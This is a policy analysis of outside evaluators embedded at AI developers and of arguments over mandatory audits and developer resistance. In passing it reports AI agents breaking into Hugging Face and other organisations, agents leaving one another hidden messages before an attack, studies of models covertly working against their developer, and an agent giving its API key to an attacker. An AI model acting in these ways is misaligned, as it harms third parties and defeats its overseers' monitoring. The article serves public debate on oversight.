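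| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion | No length reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI has redacted confidential material |
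| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety-case documents, pre-approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | No length reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

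Apollo also can't freely publish what OpenAI's staff tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and half-remembered facts, but it also makes the findings that are hardest to document, such as pressure on a safety team, the least likely to reach the public.

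#### The charge that OpenAI fell short

Critics immediately said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow. Von Arx added that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something awkward to report might well keep quiet.

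OpenAI had recently dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety employees. Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap, because outsiders can check claims about a company's conduct only if they have access inside the company.

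OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and the company says it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, in an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is worded so loosely that OpenAI can plausibly comply with it without meeting Altman's pledge.

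The critics are right on any ordinary reading of "employee-like", but the agreements are still worth having. Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, concerns evidence that outsiders can't get any other way. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce's planned second stage would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. If OpenAI carries out that stage and publishes the results, it will have disclosed part of the decision-making that the first phase leaves out.

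### What METR had asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed "alignment assessments" to understand the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. METR would survey misalignment broadly and examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, METR said that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Developers would also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access.

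METR's position at Anthropic comes close to this, apart from the model architecture. Its agreement with OpenAI is much narrower, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the proposal. Even a thorough study of one training run can't replace a broad survey, because an agent might behave well throughout that run but badly in another, or only after OpenAI has put it to use. Apollo's terms also fall short on interviews, which are not really private if the employer has to approve them or be told about them first.

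METR is an interested party because it would carry out many of these assessments itself. But its experience at OpenAI in the summer supports much of what it asks for. The team misunderstood part of the attack until it received a broader set of transcripts, and the limits on scope kept it from examining the causes.

### Results so far

The embedded evaluators have published little so far. After its team's new access became public, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report: the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. As of 23 November, METR's website listed no wider assessment of Anthropic and no second Frontier Risk Report. Transluce's first six weeks will be over by the end of December and Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027, if both periods began when OpenAI signed the agreements.

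## What is the case for making outside access compulsory, and the case against?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave their evaluators access, and each company made the final decision on the terms. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026, roughly three out of four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A mandate would therefore have public support, though that support isn't evidence that it would work.

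"Mandatory audits" can cover four separate legal duties: to publish information, to admit an assessor, to act on what the assessor finds, and to seek permission before releasing a model. A government could impose one without the others. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish information but not to admit an assessor. The four duties would have affected the Hugging Face break-in very differently.

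| Duty | What the law would require | Likely effect on the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | Documents such as a safety framework, test summaries and incident reports | Small: readers could have asked which internal tests OpenAI monitored, but only if its documents had been detailed enough to raise the question |
| To admit an assessor | Entry for an outsider, with a guaranteed minimum of access to models, records and staff | Possibly large: agents were leaving one another messages two months before the attack, and an assessor who read the logs might have noticed |
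| To act on a finding | A fix, a pause or at least a reasoned reply when an assessor reports a problem | Large if an assessor had reported the messages, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert about them and let the evaluation continue |
| To seek permission before release | Approval from an official or a licensed body before customers get the model | None: the agents were taking an internal test |

### Harm to people who had no say

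The standard reason for regulating private choices is that they can harm people outside the decision, which economists call an externality. A developer deciding how carefully to test will count the losses it expects to bear itself, but if its agents break into another company's servers, or a thief uses its model for cyberattacks, strangers bear much of the damage. The developer will therefore tend to take less care than would be best for everyone. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes this argument. It objects that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent, and concludes that independent experts should scrutinise their precautions.

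Suppose an audit costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 2%. On average, it prevents $5 million of damage, which leaves society $4 million better off. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the audit saves it an average of $500,000, so it declines because the audit costs more than that.

Customers may not make up for this by insisting on checks. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares AI with buildings. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI may prefer a lax inspector, because they don't bear the full risk either.

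An opponent of mandates can answer that courts should make developers pay for all the harm they cause and leave them to choose their own precautions. That would work for many accidents, but not when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when victims don't know that anyone has harmed them, as happened to at least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Still, the externality argument shows only that developers will take too little care, and outside assessment won't correct that unless the assessor's findings have consequences.

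### Why developers may not open up on their own

Scrutiny takes time and may delay a release. A developer that accepts it alone can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Developers who would all accept scrutiny if their competitors did might therefore all avoid it, and a rule that binds everyone would solve this problem. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, she made a similar case that people building AI feel pressure to move quickly, so policy should change their incentives and give them more time for safety testing.

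The autumn of 2026 is a partial counterexample. Anthropic was the first to promise to host evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it the same day, so openness evidently has some commercial or political value. But both companies had just had a summer of embarrassing break-ins, and OpenAI went on to sign agreements much narrower than its promise. Competition may lead companies to promise more access than they give. But a mandate in one country does little about foreign rivals that face no such duty at home.

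A second weakness of voluntary access is that the company can narrow or end it. In June, for example, OpenAI required approval of METR's text, a month after the Frontier Risk Report had appeared without any company veto. Evaluators may also soften a report because they could lose access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing findings. In his deliberately silly example, an evaluator gives a company a favourable report partly because he fears it will never invite him back.

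Some assessors depend less than others on developers' goodwill. A member of Redwood Research writes in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that Redwood doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence. The public would still lose any findings that depend on inside access. A legal right of access would let an assessor publish a harsh finding and still return the following year.

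Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, went further in August 2023, writing that any regime that "hinges on voluntary compliance" would fail to prevent harm. *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes the passage. The record since then is more mixed. No law required OpenAI to invite outsiders in, but it did, and they corrected its account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

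Compulsion might make access worse. OpenAI's researchers spoke openly to those investigators, whereas a company facing a legal inspector might send its lawyers. But employees may not feel free to speak under the voluntary system either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a statute could protect employees who talk to an assessor and still let companies offer more access than it requires.

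### The case for access before release

Safety inspections often happen just before a product goes on sale. METR's 2025 essay explains why this timing suits cars, toys and medical devices better than AI. Those products mainly endanger the consumer, so a test before sale comes early enough. But a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, and the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

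A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but theft of the weights is harder to undo. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anyone uses the results. It concludes that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, disclose how they decide to build more powerful models, and let outsiders examine their precautions.

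When METR wrote this, it was mostly a forecast. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) could cite actual attacks in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. These attacks happened during research and testing, so safeguards on a commercial product would not have prevented them. MacCarthy and Beier quote Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants rules for "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as for public releases.

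The attacks are a good reason to let assessors in early, but they do little to support requiring a licence at release, although that sounds like the toughest of the four duties. The licensing office would have had no application to consider. Developers would have to seek permission earlier, an approach OpenAI once supported. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, the company suggested that developers could need a licence to create models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. The advantage of this rule is that developers would not need approval for models expected to stay within that level of capability. Its weakness is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so officials would have to rely on forecasts.

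An office also couldn't sensibly approve every use of a model inside a company. Staff run experiments all the time, and the Hugging Face attack began with one evaluation among many. An assessor with continuing access can follow that work without delaying it. METR didn't propose a permit for internal use, though it still considered tests before release necessary.

Giving outsiders early access does not guarantee that problems will be prevented. METR's assessment of OpenAI's internal agents ended in March, before the agents began leaving one another messages, so METR could hardly have spotted them. Even if METR had seen the messages, it had no power to make OpenAI act on them.

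### What a pass is worth

The most basic objection to compulsory assessment is that assessors don't yet know how to do it well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that results can vary for more reasons with each step from a single model to a full system, and then to several interacting agents. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If the public still treats a pass as proof of safety, people may relax precautions they would otherwise have kept.

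Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous flaw and a compulsory test catches half of them, so 5 flawed models reach customers instead of 10. If customers trust the certificate so much that they give certified models twice as much sensitive work, those 5 can do as much harm as the 10 would have done. In that case, society has paid for a test that did not reduce the harm.

Scholl's precedent for false assurance is the grading of loan packages before the crash of 2008. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the packages, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but they still gave their highest grade to packages that didn't deserve it. Strictness would only have lost them business, because the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects private AI auditors to compete in the same way,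 on speed and cost.

He is criticizing a scheme that developers could choose to join in return for partial protection from lawsuits. The danger he describes is greatest when passing brings the company something valuable, such as legal protection or permission to sell, because the company then has a reason to look for a lenient assessor. A company has less reason to do so if it must admit an assessor who only reports what they find. Such a duty also depends less on perfect tests, because a test that could never show a model was safe can still be useful if it exposes a flaw.

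A mandate may also lock in poor tests, a risk that California avoided by letting developers design their own. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, proposes that the government set the outcomes that AI must achieve and license competing expert organisations to verify them. The experts could then change their methods without waiting for a new law.

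Judging verifiers by results works better for common failures than for rare catastrophes. An official can check how often the models a verifier has approved leak customers' data, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause a pandemic. If the government learns that a verifier was careless only after a disaster, taking away its licence will come much too late. For the gravest risks, the government would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

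A badly drafted law can also set too narrow a scope. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). CDT supports careful outside assessment and lists eight factors it will need to be effective. It warns that a badly built regime could overlook the most important causes of risk, or do more to protect AI companies than people.

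### Moats and queues

Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses, called in the *New York Times* for Congress to mandate audits of developers' safety claims. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, objected in *The Federal AI Moat* (2026) that audits impose fixed costs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can easily absorb but a start-up with seven engineers can't. It argued that a rule sold as protection for the public would therefore protect the biggest companies from competition. It also noted that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

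The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies sometimes lobby for rules that hurt small rivals more, and OpenAI backs a federal bill that would bring outside evaluators into frontier developers. But exemptions address most of the concern about cost. If an audit costs $1 million, a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, and the seven engineers would pay nothing. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though, so a small company with a very capable model would also escape the audit.

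The objection in amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* is harder to answer. The newsletter concedes that the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, but it worries about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms could inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, it argues, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban that nobody had voted for.

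Frontier AI could easily face such a shortage, given how few organisations do this work and how small their teams are. The harm would depend on what the law requires. If a developer needs approval before it can release a model, a nine-month queue means nine months without revenue, and a new company may run out of money while it waits. If the developer only has to admit an assessor once a year, a late assessor leaves the public less informed but doesn't stop the developer from selling. A duty to publish needs no assessor. A government that wants to require approval before release could therefore reasonably start with compulsory access while the supply of assessors grows.

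### Capture and political pressure

The Dossier also asks who would staff the independent bodies. It argues that most people who can evaluate a frontier model work for the companies under review or for institutions those companies support. If auditors or regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture, a mandate gives legal weight to biased judgements. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both auditor bills that Governor Newsom signed, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can also create a conflict of interest.

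Those contracts already exist without any mandate, so capture is at least as much a problem for voluntary access. But capture can do more harm when the assessor has more power. Readers can compare a captured auditor's published report with other evidence, whereas a captured licensing office could approve a favoured company's model and keep a competitor waiting, and outsiders might never learn why.

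Governments can also misuse power over developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. Whether or not the two decisions were justified, the public had little chance to examine the reasons for them. Officials with a right to inspect unreleased models might also be interested in how their own intelligence services could use them.

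Unlike opponents of mandates, Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing and transparency, because the government already pressures developers with laws written for other purposes. The agency would have to follow written procedures, and companies could challenge it in court. Their case is persuasive up to a point, but a new statute wouldn't remove the old powers. An administration could use the agency when that suited it and export controls when it didn't. This worry applies most to a requirement to get government permission, which lets officials stop a product, and less to a duty to admit an independent assessor who doesn't answer to the president.

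### Which harms the assessor looks for

Assessors have limited time, so a law that sends them to look for catastrophic risks may draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to CDT's September work, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Developers may well prefer this emphasis, because an audit that finds no sign of a bioweapon is good publicity, and a finding that their model treats job applicants unfairly would give the applicants grounds for a lawsuit.

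Lawmakers could respond by adding discrimination to the auditor's list, but the two kinds of harm often require evidence from different places. Whether a model helps with a pathogen depends largely on the model and its safeguards, which an assessor can study at the developer. Discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the model, which a team embedded at OpenAI can't see. A civil-rights bill from Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono, described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, reflects this difference by providing for outside checks at several stages of both development and use. The objection is a good reason not to treat access to frontier developers as the whole of AI regulation, but a weaker reason to refuse that access, unless it would compete with other regulation for the same assessors or political effort.

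### When an assessor finds something

Bogen's main concern is what happens after the assessment. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Requiring developers to admit assessors takes away some of their privacy but does little to protect the public if they may ignore every finding.

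The immaturity of evaluation is a reason for caution, because a mistaken assessor could force a company to fix something that isn't broken. But a warning doesn't have to be certain to justify action. Suppose that pausing an internal test costs $20 million and would prevent a $500 million accident if the warning is correct. The pause is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 4% chance of being right, because $20 million is 4% of $500 million. If the pause costs $200 million, the chance must exceed 40%. The law could therefore require cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and reserve long or costly ones for strong evidence. However, nobody knows these probabilities well, and the developer and the assessor will each have reasons to favour a different estimate.

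The lightest version of the duty avoids that dispute by requiring developers only to respond. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services and so has an interest in the matter, suggested to NTIA that companies should have to disclose any outside assurance or say that they had done no accountability work. A law could treat outside reviewers' findings the same way, requiring a developer to fix the problem or publish its reasons for not doing so. For example, after METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report relied on too small a survey, Anthropic would have had to run a better one or defend the original. The reply might be unconvincing, but in California a materially false statement about catastrophic risk would expose the company to a penalty.

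## Why do developers resist outside access?

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed California bills on independent verification and promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, but in early October they were still negotiating what those evaluators could publish. Developers give or imply several reasons for keeping control. Some are good reasons to limit who sees a piece of evidence, but others, if accepted, would prevent any outsider from ever seeing it.

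### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks with evaluators told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared findings could reveal trade secrets, and that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Amodei had promised the opposite three weeks earlier. By 8 October Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted, according to one person. Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, before working out what Faculty could see or how it would report.

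Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It said only new evaluators need its approval. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

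Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic denied only that the account was true of all its talks. OpenAI's answer doesn't define "confidential", and a contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything that isn't already public, a right to redact gives a company nearly as much power as a right to edit. A developer could use it to protect a training recipe, or to hide that a monitor had been off for a month. The agreements of the following weeks differ on this point, since Anthropic confined its redactions to categories set in advance.

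More than 200 researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that set out evaluators' minimum conditions. The letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Trade secrets

Much of a developer's lead is know-how, such as which training methods work and which expensive ideas failed. People remember this knowledge when they leave, and nobody can make them give it back. According to Reuters' sources, companies told evaluators they were worried that the evaluators' staff would take it to rivals. The sources didn't describe an actual leak, but the fear is reasonable. A good evaluator has skills that a competitor would pay for, and a competitor that learned a training method this way would be unlikely to announce it.

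The parties discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce the risk, but an evaluator could still take a job with a rival a month after leaving, which a waiting period would address more directly. Exclusivity is also a serious constraint when there are so few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it later agreed to do. Applying it to individuals would be much less restrictive, and METR's team at Anthropic already works apart from its colleagues.

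METR shows how far an assessor can go to keep secrets. In February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. They also make a private copy of METR's analysis code for each evaluation, so that colleagues can't infer anything from changes to the shared version. In mock questioning, a trainer tries to get sensitive information out of new staff.

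Some of the rules cover leaks that most people wouldn't think of. A calendar entry may appear on the display outside a meeting room. An employee who truthfully says that METR does not have access to a particular model helps a listener work out which models it does have access to. Staff also shouldn't bet on public prediction markets about things they know from their work.

These rules limit what the public can learn. METR asks its staff not to make sweeping comments about developers based on private information, such as saying that no company is close to some capability. This is fair to the companies that shared the information, but it means that the outsiders who know most about the state of the field often can't talk about it.

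A harder problem is that a company's most valuable secrets may also be the evidence an assessor needs to judge a model's risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. OpenAI's training methods, for example, are commercially valuable but may also explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's system for storing data puts architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category, which makes sense because a leak of any of them could hurt a developer. But they need different treatment when deciding what to publish, because the public loses little if an architecture stays secret for years but may need to know about an incident within days.

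Trade secrecy is a good reason to show a training method to only a few outsiders and have them publish only their conclusion about it. But developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though employees can leave for a rival, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse those few outsiders access.

### Theft through the assessor

Anyone who holds a developer's data or a key to its models is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems, which provide the best test of this worry.

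In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The server held an API key, a credential that lets software use a developer's models and charges the use to an account. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app, much of which AI had written, silently switched the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, METR suspects by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent provided it.

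Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice because it received no bill for the credits and was used to seeing odd error messages, since its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing. The developer also offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The second attack began in early May. Hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, scanned METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent its staff fraudulent messages. They used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a flaw in its public website for viewing test transcripts that let anyone who found it read unpublished evaluation data. METR had meant the site's database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output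 had got in by mistake. The attackers probed the relevant part of the site in passing but, as far as METR can tell, missed the flaw. METR took the site down when it learned of the campaign and put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found it.

METR calls both incidents near misses, which seems right. In March, the attacker got only what any customer could buy because the researcher had no credentials for sensitive models, so METR's internal barriers worked. Those barriers failed in May, and METR was lucky that a friendly stranger found the mistake. About a month before the first theft, METR had published a long list of its security controls, including preapproved devices and a check on each request to a model, but these did not protect a key stored on a researcher's personal server.

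This is METR's own account, and several AI companies saw it before publication and prompted small changes of wording. But those companies had commercial reasons to worry about METR's security and still kept working with it, so they evidently thought they could manage the risk. METR's *Updates* includes a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the post about the attacks. OpenAI also let METR stress-test its internal monitoring in the autumn.

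Outside assessors can also accidentally harm third parties. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test at Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, in which a model should have had no internet connection but did. The test's fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, so the model broke into that website. Developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests, so the incident is an argument for holding both to the same security standard.

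After the attacks, METR separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security, added alerts for unusual spending and began reviewing apps before researchers put them online. The most effective protection, though, is to keep the evidence on the developer's own computers, where neither attack on METR would have reached it. Cryptography may eventually let developers prove some facts without showing the evidence.

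### Delay and staff time

Developers who complain about the price of audits are probably more concerned about delay than the fee. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. If the launch had to wait four weeks for 20 business days of outside testing, the developer would forgo $140 million. That is more than 200 times the $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the upper estimate for the cheapest level of audit. The true loss would be smaller because some customers would buy a month later anyway, but in a close race others would go to a competitor and stay there.

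Most of the delay from outside assessment is avoidable. Assessors can start while the model is still training and use the last few days to check that the final version behaves like the earlier versions they studied. They would have to repeat some tests if the model changed a lot late in training. The delay is a reason to time outside assessment carefully, but it has no bearing on whether to allow it.

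Outside access also takes staff time, though this is a smaller burden. If each of six embedded evaluators spent five hours a week questioning employees, they would use 30 hours of staff time a week, less than one full-time job at a company with thousands of workers. The burden would be heavier than it sounds, because most questions would go to the same few safety researchers, often just before a release. Good records would reduce it somewhat, because evaluators could search the logs instead of asking engineers what they contain.

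If the company protected its secrets by having an employee watch each of the six evaluators throughout a 40-hour week, supervision would take 240 hours of staff time, eight times as much as the interviews. Employees would also speak less freely with a colleague listening. Supervision makes more sense in the rooms where evaluators handle the most valuable secrets than in every conversation.

### Lawsuits and share offerings

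An assessor's report can show that a company knew about a danger, and when, which helps someone suing it for negligence. Even fairly dull disclosures can help a claimant. Under California's training-data law, a developer's summary might tell an illustrator which dataset to search for her drawings and when the developer collected that data, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The summary need not list individual works, so it gives her a lead but probably not proof.

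In its account of the October talks, Reuters noted the prospect of very large share offerings by AI companies seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks to its business. If an evaluator reported just before the sale that the company's monitoring didn't work, the company might have to rewrite its prospectus and accept a lower price, which gives it an incentive to resist outside access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited this incentive in its reply to Reuters, and the account contains no evidence that it drove their demands.

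Developers have a fair complaint if an evaluator's finding is wrong, because it could cost investors a great deal before anyone corrected it. They could therefore reasonably ask to see a draft, correct factual errors and publish a reply alongside the report. Evaluators with inside knowledge should also not trade the company's shares, much as METR already warns its staff against using prediction markets.

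If the finding is correct, the complaint has little force, because suppressing it would only shift the loss to people who bought shares without knowing about the problem, or to victims who couldn't prove their case. Of all the developers' reasons, fear of accurate findings comes closest to an argument that nobody should look, since an outside report that is never written can't be used as evidence in court.

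### Dangerous detail

A report detailing exactly how testers got past a safeguard may help others do the same. Jailbreaks are the obvious example, but a list of gaps in a company's internal monitoring would also help a thief or a dishonest employee. This danger is real whether or not disclosure would hurt the company's profits.

Redaction addresses much of this concern if someone independent sees what the developer removed. Anthropic let METR see and comment on the redactions in its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work (METR, 2026), as it had for its 2025 pilot risk report.

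For flaws that a developer can fix, delaying publication may be enough. In May, a researcher privately reported a security flaw in METR's website, METR fixed it and paid a reward, and the public heard about it later. Software companies have long used this procedure, and it would suit most weaknesses in AI safeguards. But it needs a deadline, or a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. Some information, such as a workable route to a pathogen, should stay secret even after the deadline. A small number of qualified assessors can still read it, and they are best able to tell whether a developer is exaggerating the danger.

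### The constitutional objection

American developers can also object to compulsory publication on the ground that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, is making this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it.

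xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continued. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company claims that the law unlawfully compels speech, destroys its property by exposing trade secrets and is too vague to obey. Much depends on how demanding a test the courts apply to the speech claim. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California wants a much more lenient test that would leave it wide freedom to require disclosure.

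Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 and applied a test between the two. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. That test requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on this point, and he left open whether such general summaries are much use to consumers.

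xAI's trade-secret claim failed because the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, PPC Land reported. Similarly, a developer that wants to withhold a passage from the public should be able to tell an assessor which secret it contains.

In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich defend the law. They compare the summaries to an ingredient label and point out that the law doesn't require developers to disclose weights or source code. Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against xAI. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, is more concerned and describes a tension between the law and efforts to protect AI secrets.

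xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported.

A broad win for xAI could endanger not only training-data summaries but also laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but lawyers there would cite it.

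#### Facts and forecasts

Developers may learn more about SB 53's prospects from a climate case. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws challenged by the US Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby) and other groups. By two votes to one, it let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court objected to the risk reports because they require predictive and subjective judgements. The ruling is preliminary, and a higher court may change it.

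The judges were not considering AI, but a developer could use the same distinction. A test score, a security breach or the number of outside evaluators is a fact about the company's own operations, like its emissions. An assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is a forecast, so it looks more like a climate-risk report. California could answer that SB 53 only requires a developer to summarise assessments it has made under its own framework, so the summary is a fact about the developer's conduct. A court might accept either argument.

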